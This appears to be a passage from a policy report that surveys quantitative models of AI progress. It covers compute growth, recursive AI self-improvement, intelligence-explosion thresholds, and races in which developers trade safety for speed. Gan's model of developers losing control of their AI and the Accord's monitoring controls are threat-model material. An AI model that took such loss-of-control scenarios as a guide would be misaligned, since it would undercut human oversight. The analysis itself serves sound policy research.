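Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that it fails for the most important innovation, the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. To reach an easy target for predicting text, an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, needed about eight times as much training compute as a transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. Most of the later refinements they tried saved the same modest proportion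 of compute at every size. At small scale, all the innovations they tested together reduced compute by less than a factor of ten.

Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the study's results account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both save more as compute grows. This suggests that much of what earlier studies measured as steady algorithmic progress came from developers applying a few inventions at ever larger scale.

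The measured rate of progress then depends on which model is used as the baseline. In one example, a series of increasingly large modern models gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so it shows no progress by that measure. A rate estimated against old models may therefore be a poor guide to how fast a developer can improve on its current models.

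This changes the predicted effect of a policy. Suppose time horizons are doubling every seven months, and a law halves the growth of training compute but doesn't restrict experiments. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms keep improving at the old rate, so horizon growth falls by only 26% and month-long tasks arrive about nine months late. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the benefit of better algorithms also grows more slowly, and the delay is closer to the full 27 months.

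The study's evidence has large gaps. The biggest model it trained had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the frontier models of 2023, and its extrapolated totals are sensitive to how LSTMs would perform at sizes nobody has tried. It also doesn't cover the reinforcement learning of the past two years. It still gives good reason not to assume that algorithmic progress would continue regardless of compute. A forecaster makes that assumption by capping compute growth but still multiplying by three each year for algorithmic progress.

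### How long compute can keep growing

Compute growth could slow even without a law restricting it. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that chip supply would allow training runs in 2030 between 5,000 and 300,000 times larger than GPT-4's. Its later work has focused more on how long expansion takes. According to *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes around six months, while building a data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors who want to see returns before committing more money have to wait longer at each stage. On the old trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

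In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold a year at Anthropic, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared in company spending. A slower build-out also does not affect training immediately. Epoch AI expected that companies could keep expanding training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute.

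The model of Whitfill and colleagues assumes a fixed split of compute between training and experiments, and they put training at about a tenth of the total in an appendix. A company could instead raise training's share to 40%, which would quadruple training compute and cut experiment compute by a third. With their estimates, the time horizon would be about 57% longer, equal to four or five months of progress at the old pace. A company can make this shift only once, and the gain comes first because the effects of running fewer experiments take time to appear.

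Developers have also increased training compute by making each run longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It argues that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, a limit that frontier developers would reach around 2027.

The world's supply of chips also limits growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If those rates continued and both companies grew at OpenAI's rate from a combined 20% share, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they could grow no faster than the industry.

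Compute growth may be slowing across the industry as well. Epoch AI finds that newly added computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, though the signs of further slowing since 2024 aren't statistically significant. If a leading developer's compute growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, its compute would double about two-thirds as often. In the proportional model, with a baseline doubling time of seven months, AI would then become capable of month-long tasks about 14 months later.

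Money looks less likely to be the first constraint, even though Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the largest cloud companies were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to spend more on equipment than their operations bring in. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for computing infrastructure that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Broadcom, which profits from the chips it helps supply, partially guarantees most of the loans for chips, but investors lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee at a higher interest rate. Lenders took these risks on future growth during a boom year, so the deals don't show what they would do in a slump.

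### OpenAI's plans have changed

The spending forecast behind the 2033 date is now outdated. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported an increase to $750 billion by 2030. Stan also describes a July presentation with a higher figure, $856 billion, which appears in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Shilov, 2026) as well.

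A larger total doesn't remove the slowdown. The model's forecast depends on how fast compute grows each year, which the totals don't give directly. But Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the totals cover 2026 to 2030 and spending rises by the same percentage every year, spending would grow about 45% a year under the $600 billion plan and about 65% under the $856 billion plan. Chips have also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so compute would grow 1.9-fold a year under the first plan and 2.1-fold under the second, both far below the recent fourfold. Horizon growth would fall to 46% of its old rate under the first plan and 55% under the second. Compared with horizons doubling every seven months, month-long tasks would come about 32 months late under the first plan and 22 months late under the second.

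Real spending would probably grow quickly at first and slow down later, so early milestones would be delayed less than this. The totals also include compute for serving users, and a company with fast-growing sales might devote a rising share of its compute to that. A modeller would need the yearly figures and the share meant for research to rerun the scenario properly.

The plan also depends on sales. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027 and its cash burn to be $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. If revenue falls short, the company would probably cut both hiring and chip purchases, and the version of the model without staff would give the better estimate. The version with staff would be better for estimating the effect of a legal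 cap on compute that didn't restrict hiring.

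## How do models treat AI that speeds up AI research?

The compute-based model in the last section applies only until AI systems do enough research to speed up their own improvement. OpenAI may be approaching that point. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In models with research feedback, research effort can rise as AI improves.

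### Why research slows down without help

Most of these models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology improves. Applied to AI, it is:

yearly improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find, as θ does in Whitfill and colleagues' equation, where experiments are the only research effort.

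The exponent 1 − β is the self-feedback elasticity, the percentage by which yearly improvement rises when existing algorithms are 1% better. If it is 1, a research team of constant size can keep doubling efficiency every year. If it is 0, the team adds the same amount of efficiency every year, so if the first doubling takes one year, the next takes two and the one after takes four.

Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that researchers can find each idea only once and have already used some of the easiest, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Studies of software, AI algorithms, and industries from farming to semiconductors put the self-feedback elasticity well below 1. Steady progress has therefore needed ever more research effort. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as R, a ratio Cunningham and colleagues call the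 return to research.

### When the loop sustains itself

Their baseline model adds two links. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine AI capability, C, and capability then raises research output alongside human labour. Better algorithms produce better AI, which finds still better algorithms. The strength of this core loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress keeps accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute if:

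self-feedback elasticity + (elasticity of research output to C × elasticity of C to A) > 1

As an invented example, suppose the self-feedback elasticity is 0.4, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.8%, and 1% more capability raises research output by 0.5%. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes 15% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the eleventh takes four years.

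If 1% more capability instead raises research output by 0.9%, the total is 1.12, and each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before. The eleventh would take about five months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about twelve and a half years, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency at that point. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical result, and they think the elasticities would probably change before then.

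AI might improve only part of the training process. If two processes each use half the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute one of them needs, overall efficiency only doubles. Some code also has a hard limit, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. In these cases, growth would speed up only until the remaining work became the bottleneck.

METR found a similar pattern on a small scale when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human work fell much more slowly. The agents' spending curve comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about research on frontier models.

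AI might also become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at work that is harder to judge. Algorithmic efficiency could then improve faster while most of the economy changed little. A scenario about research speed therefore needs an assumption about how quickly AI improves at other work before it can describe effects on jobs or output.

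### Where the 15% and 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on their condition, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency adds as much. Gaining one point therefore requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if each extra point also raises research productivity by at least 15%, because that is enough to produce the next point.

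Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have needed to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive. The actual gain is unknown, so the paper estimates it roughly by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff surveyed about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, while 15% a point would have produced a ninefold gain.

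The calculation helps show what companies should measure, but it is weak evidence about which side of the threshold they are on. The table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects the result.

| Assumption | Gain per point needed | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows tenfold a year | 32% | 9% |
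| AI has only doubled research productivity | 15% | 4% |

The second row uses Anson Ho's 2026 estimate, which covers all stages of training and would reverse the paper's conclusion. The third row is an illustration, although OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. The last row uses the top of the 1.4-to-2-times range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

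Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes how much faster people work, and research output rises by less than that when experiments take as long as before. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points have probably been worth more than the early ones because better models have taken over more of the work. The paper therefore doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

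### From Davidson's model to the AI Futures Model

Earlier models estimated when AI would automate research and how quickly capability would rise afterwards. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson defines AGI as AI that could readily perform almost all cognitive tasks. The framework then estimates how soon effective compute will reach that amount.

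*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, summarises the feedback in Davidson's model, which splits AI research into many tasks and assumes that AI can take over more of them as effective compute grows. Automating tasks adds to research effort, which improves software according to a Jones-type equation, and better software raises effective compute. The crucial input is the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them. A narrow gap produces a fast takeoff. With Davidson's original settings, AGI arrived in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and updating those inputs in the same equations moves the median date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

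The AI Futures Model keeps this structure but uses evidence from benchmarks instead of comparisons with the human brain, which are the usual way to guess how much compute AGI would need. Its first version, from December 2025, estimated how the time horizon rises with effective compute and assumed that the Automated Coder would arrive when the horizon reached a particular length. The AI Futures Project now defines the Automated Coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The user enters paths for compute and human labour.

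AI coders let a company set up experiments faster, but this helps less as compute for running the experiments becomes scarce. AI can also improve research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, so that the company learns more from each one. After the Automated Coder arrives, the fastest simulated takeoffs usually depend on taste improving faster than ideas become harder to find.

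The simulations range from a takeoff that lasts a few months to one that stalls until the company gets more compute. With the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland raised the three-year figure to 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing.

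In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon currently takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, though no experiment has established the right horizon. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

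In August 2026, the AI Futures Project responded to that weakness by adding two other ways to set the threshold. Its median dates then became slightly earlier. One method extrapolates company revenue. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, with uplift minus one doubling every five months, and expected the Automated Coder at an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

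Kokotajlo is somewhat encouraged that the three methods give similar dates. The methods aren't fully independent, because the same forecasters chose the parameters, and the Project acknowledges that these forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The simple uplift calculation has the same problem as METR's chart, because it makes uplift depend on the date. The full model makes uplift depend on effective compute instead. If a policy halved the growth of effective compute, the doubling time in the simple calculation would rise to about ten months and the date would move to early 2030.

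The same numbers can be roughly compared with the 15% threshold. The Project assumes that the Epoch Capabilities Index is rising by 15 points a year, so the excess doubles about every six points. One more point makes coding about 6% faster when uplift is 2 and 9% faster when it is 4, and the gain never exceeds 12%. If the threshold is 15%, faster coding alone would therefore not sustain an acceleration, which fits the AI Futures Model's emphasis on research taste. The full model is somewhat more favourable to acceleration because its doubling time shortens as coding approaches full automation.

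The August forecasts are conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing them down. Before August, the Project hadn't settled on this assumption. Some of its forecasters were making it, while the supplementary material implied an adjustment for slowdowns. A policymaker can use the new dates as a forecast of what to expect if governments don't intervene, but changes since April may partly reflect the clarified assumption rather than new evidence about the technology.

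### Can more researchers make up for missing compute?

If millions of AI researchers became available but the chips for experiments did not increase, research might speed up greatly or hardly at all, depending on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Two inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows an illustrative case in which labour and experiments start with equal weight, and research labour then grows 100-fold while compute for experiments stays fixed.

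| Elasticity of substitution | Research output after a 100-fold rise in labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 times as high |
| 1 | 10 times as high |
| 2 | about 30 times as high |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research output. A loop that looked strong at first would weaken as AI labour became abundant while experiments stayed scarce. With an elasticity of 2, a company could keep speeding up research by adding AI researchers.

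Whitfill and Wu's data support either answer, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. If researchers do need larger experiments as frontier models grow, they can run fewer useful experiments each year on a fixed stock of chips.

Better data could come from experiments inside companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human staff. Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

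Past data may also overstate the bottleneck. Lifland expects companies with plentiful AI labour to choose research that needs less compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that existing algorithms tend to work best at large scale, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers developed them while compute was growing quickly. Under a long-lasting cap on compute, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs, so an elasticity estimated during that period of growth might be wrong.

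The loop could also increase compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several connected feedback loops, including one in which better AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips. Building on that work, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition under which progress accelerates if the sum of the core loop and the economic loops is above 1.

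Their calibration puts the core loop at about 0.56. If the economic loops added another 0.5 (an invented figure), the total would be 1.06 as long as companies could buy chips freely. A binding legal cap on compute would remove most of the economic part and bring the total below 1. The economic loops matter less over a few months because earning revenue and building data centres take time. Predictions for a short takeoff therefore depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, while predictions for a decade also depend on whether companies can keep buying chips.

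### Efficiency and capability

Another problem is that most of these models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if this were true, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks).

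Humans and AI systems divide the tasks between them, and because the tasks are complements, those that only humans can do hold back the rest. In the calibrated model, which uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, the maximum research output with unlimited AI labour is:

human-only output × (share of tasks that only humans can do)^(−2.6)

If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited compute raises research output no more than about sixfold. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is nearly 370-fold. But being able to do many tasks doesn't help much if the AI runs inefficiently. If a company's chips can run the equivalent of three times its human staff, automating every task can at most quadruple its research output, because its total labour is only four times what it was.

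A lasting acceleration with fixed compute and staff therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. Tadepalli calculates a return for each. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times the maximum research output possible with unlimited compute doubles for the same increase in effort. Both returns must exceed 1 for the acceleration to last.

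Existing estimates of algorithmic progress give an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the distribution of task lengths to estimate a capability return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. When a simulation drew all the uncertain inputs at random, progress became explosive in 49% of cases. The true probability may well be lower, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and for experiments.

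Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, which is also why the conclusion reversed in the second row of the earlier table.

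The capability result needs more caution because it assumes that an AI with a longer time horizon on METR's tasks can do a correspondingly larger share of real research. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's research tasks gives some reason to doubt this assumption. If AI remains unable to do tasks that need judgement for much longer than its time horizon suggests, capability could be the limiting factor after all.

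The 9% from Cunningham and colleagues is about whether the loop has been strong enough to sustain itself at recent levels of AI use. Tadepalli's 49% is about what eventually happens if AI keeps taking over research tasks at a steady rate. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the loop could be too weak today and still become self-sustaining later.

### Entering a policy into the models

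*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold using a reproduction number, which epidemiologists use to judge whether an outbreak will grow. Here, the number is the research gain from better AI, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Unlike the other models' thresholds, this one comes with an explicit delay between an improvement and the better AI researcher that results from it. The table shows which conditions each model can represent.

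| Condition | Cunningham and colleagues | AI Futures Model | Tadepalli | Burtsev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute stops growing | Yes | Yes | No | Only as slower research overall |
| AI takes over research more slowly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A limit on experiments | In the version with bottlenecks | Yes | No | Only as weaker feedback |
| A longer gap between AI models | No | Partly, through simulated training runs | No | Yes |

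Limits on training compute have a larger effect in a model with feedback. Suppose that training compute, algorithmic efficiency and human research effort have each tripled every year, and that the self-feedback elasticity is 0. If AI doesn't help with research, halving the growth of training compute cuts the growth of effective compute by 25%. If the core loop has a strength of 0.25, a model fitted to the same history predicts a 33% cut in the long run, because part of the past progress in algorithms came from better AI, which came partly from more training compute. If training compute stopped growing, the cuts would be 50% without the core loop and 67% with it.

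These figures assume that better algorithms help equally at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme alternative in which algorithmic improvements beyond a certain point are useless without larger training runs. If training compute then stayed fixed, capability would eventually stop rising, however many ideas AI researchers produced. The AI Futures Project added a related constraint to its forecasting model in August. In the model, a company must now train a new AI system before it can benefit from better algorithms. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely in the model and lets users estimate the effect of cutting compute during a takeoff.

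A rule that people must review AI-written research code could slow automation. In Burtsev's model, such a rule reduces the share of the gain that reaches the next system. If the reproduction number would be 1.5 with no losses, it is 1.2 when 80% of the gain gets through, and improvements build on each other. If review cuts the share to 60%, it falls to 0.9, and each improvement has a smaller effect than the last. With Tadepalli's central estimates, by contrast, the capability return could fall by more than two-thirds before it became the limiting factor. Slower automation would delay an explosion in that model but might not prevent it.

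In Burtsev's model, a required testing period between AI models leaves the reproduction number unchanged but limits how often improvements can build on each other. If that number is 1.2, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.2-fold per development cycle, or 1.44-fold a year with six-month cycles and 1.2-fold a year with yearly ones.

Burtsev also shows why a rule might need to cover several companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own research, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published work and shared tools. Neither could sustain an acceleration without the other's work and tools, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to sustain one.

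A one-time cut in compute works differently from either kind of rule. In the models of Tadepalli and Burtsev, the threshold for a self-sustaining loop does not depend on the amount of compute, so halving compute would slow research without stopping the loop from sustaining itself. This result depends on the models leaving out experiments. If experiments and research labour are complements, a cut in experimental compute also reduces the benefit of better AI and could push the loop below the threshold.

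The AI Futures Model and the bottleneck version of Cunningham and colleagues' model can both represent a limit on experiments, but the user has to choose how easily labour replaces compute. In the earlier illustration, with compute for experiments held fixed, a 100-fold increase in AI labour raised research output about twofold or thirtyfold, depending on that choice. The user also has to set how much compute the company devotes to research after the limit takes effect, because none of these models predicts whether the company would move chips from serving customers to research.

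## How do models explain the pace developers choose?

To predict whether a company short of research chips would divert some from serving customers, a model must include what the company would gain and lose by doing so. The user of such a model enters a rule, a price or a level of danger, rather than a path for investment or research effort, and the model calculates which choice serves the decision-maker best. The answer depends on what the modeller thinks developers want, which is harder to measure than how many chips they own.

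Each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. Economists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own.

### One planner invests for the whole world

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy, avoids the problem of rivalry by having one imaginary planner make every investment decision. The model has three linked parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective compute. The second calculates what share of human work tasks AI can do with that compute, and how many "digital workers" can do them. The third combines digital workers, people and ordinary capital such as factories into economic output, part of which pays for more AI.

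The planner tries to maximize the total value of people's consumption, now and in the future. At each date it divides output between consumption and investment in chips, better chip designs, better algorithms and ordinary capital. In the default version it has perfect foresight, so it knows in advance how much compute each further step of automation will take.

Building quickly costs extra. For ordinary capital, the cost of adding an amount I to an existing stock K is:

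I + a × I² / (2K)

where a is a length of time. If a is one year (an invented value), enlarging the stock by 10% costs 5% more than the new capital is worth, and doubling it costs 50% more. Compute carries a similar penalty, which stops the planner from building every data centre at once.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) tested how a planner's beliefs and incentives affect its investment in AI. By default, the planner initially invests 24% of world output in AI, long before AI earns much, because automating all work would be so valuable. They then made the planner believe there was a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and made it undervalue research, as companies do when competitors can copy their ideas. Initial investment fell to about 15%. Undervaluing research made almost no difference by itself, so the drop came mainly from the doubt about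 automation.

Because investment depends on expectations, a conditional scenario has to specify when people learn about the condition. If a limit on training runs takes effect in 2030, a planner with perfect foresight would start adjusting to it today. To model an unexpected limit, the user would have to keep the planner from knowing about it until 2030.

With its default settings, the planner in *GATE* (2025) would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is not believable when OpenAI's $500 billion commitment to its Stargate project was considered enormous. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations for the gap, including expected regulation and the cost of robots, but can't tell which matters most. Epoch AI advised against treating the results as precise predictions when it announced GATE, and its impact report for 2025 lists calibrating the model with real-world data as further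 work. A user can run GATE with a tax on chips or a cap on training runs, and the direction of the response may well be right. But the model starts so far above real investment that it is a poor guide to the size of the response.

GATE also can't show what a company would do if a competitor slowed down, because the planner has no competitors.

### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that teams can win by neglecting safety. Each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Skill varies randomly between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster,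 where e is what the paper calls enmity.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any of the n teams is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ / (e × n)

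With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity among the five falls by half, the chance drops to 60%.

This race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about skill. With two teams and the same values, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own skill or both teams' skills. Teams have more reason to take risks when they know that they are behind or that a rival is close.

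The model shows how much risk the winner takes, but it has no dates, so it can't be used to estimate how much longer development would take if the teams were less hostile.

### Gan's takeoff model

Gan's model of rival companies does have dates. The shares of compute that a company gives to customers, capability research and safety research, written i, x and s, add up to 1. Capability F rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff period:

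monthly growth of F = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the company's total compute, and ε is the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to research compute, which is 0.5. The function φ represents AI's help with research, which makes research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start for the same compute. At full speed, capability takes about 15 months to get halfway to its final level and three more to reach it.

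The danger is that developers lose control of their AI. Its rate at any moment is:

monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × monthly growth of F] × e^(−S)

The first term, h, is the danger of having a model this capable in use, and it accumulates every month. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, and it accumulates with every gain in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Devoting 5% of compute to safety research for a year adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. The total hazard over the period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's target of a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

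Slowing down therefore lowers risk by giving safety knowledge longer to build up before each capability level, but raises it by exposing people to each level for longer. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only increase risk, and neither competing companies nor a regulator with Gan's objective would choose it.

### Why halving research adds only four months

The takeoff period requires a fixed total amount of research, after allowing for the help that AI gives at each capability level. A slower company takes longer to accumulate the same total. Research capacity, (x × K)^ε, doubles every year because compute doubles every six months and ε is 0.5. At full speed, with half of compute in research, the period lasts 18 months. Setting the total for any other share x equal to the total at full speed gives the length of the period, T, in months:

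2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% / x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The last bracket is 1.83. If the research share falls to 25%, the square root is 1.41, the right-hand side is 3.59, and T is 22.1 months.

Halving the share raises the time from 18 months to about 22. The time would double to 36 months if research speed were proportional to compute and compute stayed fixed. But research speed depends on the square root of compute, so even with fixed compute the time would rise only to about 25.5 months. Growth in compute cuts another three and a half months, because the slower company reaches the difficult later stages with more chips.

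By the same formula, a takeoff period of 69 months requires a research share of only 0.06%. This is Gan's result for a common rule that sets the same research share for every company to maximise their combined payoff.

### Why rivals finish in 18 months instead of 69

Each company in Gan's model cares about what it will own at the end of the period. It keeps a base value if no catastrophe occurs, and it may also win a commercial prize, worth half of the industry's final value in the calibration. The model discounts later payoffs by 0.25% a month. Each month of head start improves a company's odds of winning the prize. With three companies, one that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

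Waiting another month lowers a single company's expected payoff by 0.25% through the delay and by about 2.5% through worse odds of winning. It also reduces the hazard from that company's own AI, but this is only a third of the industry's total. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for the company only if a month of delay by all three companies would lower total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule makes all three wait, their odds of winning don't change and the whole industry's hazard falls, so a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough.

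The gap between these two thresholds exists because companies compete for the prize and because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others (the hazard externality). Gan removes each cause in turn. The 37 months in the table comes from putting Gan's 3.1% research share into the arrival formula.

| How companies choose | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
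| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts the danger to all from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the externality closes only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the relative weight to every private benefit of speed, including the prize.

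The order affects the split in months less than the split in risk. The contest accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 51 months between the race and the common rule if it is counted first, and a little under two-thirds if it is counted second. It is therefore safer to attribute most of the difference in pace to the contest than to attribute most of the difference in risk to it.

A company that slows down by itself changes little. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. By the arrival formula, they finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. If one company slowed slightly from racing speed, the others would slow down if the prize were larger than Gan assumes and speed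 up if it were smaller.

If companies immediately published every capability finding, they would develop AI at the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone setting a limit. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would raise the danger from everyone's AI, including its own. Gan presents this as an ideal case. Some competition would remain if companies delayed releases or kept research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the companies published.

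### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. Each company promised internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team that checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Its text acknowledges that legislators may later turn the promised steps into law.

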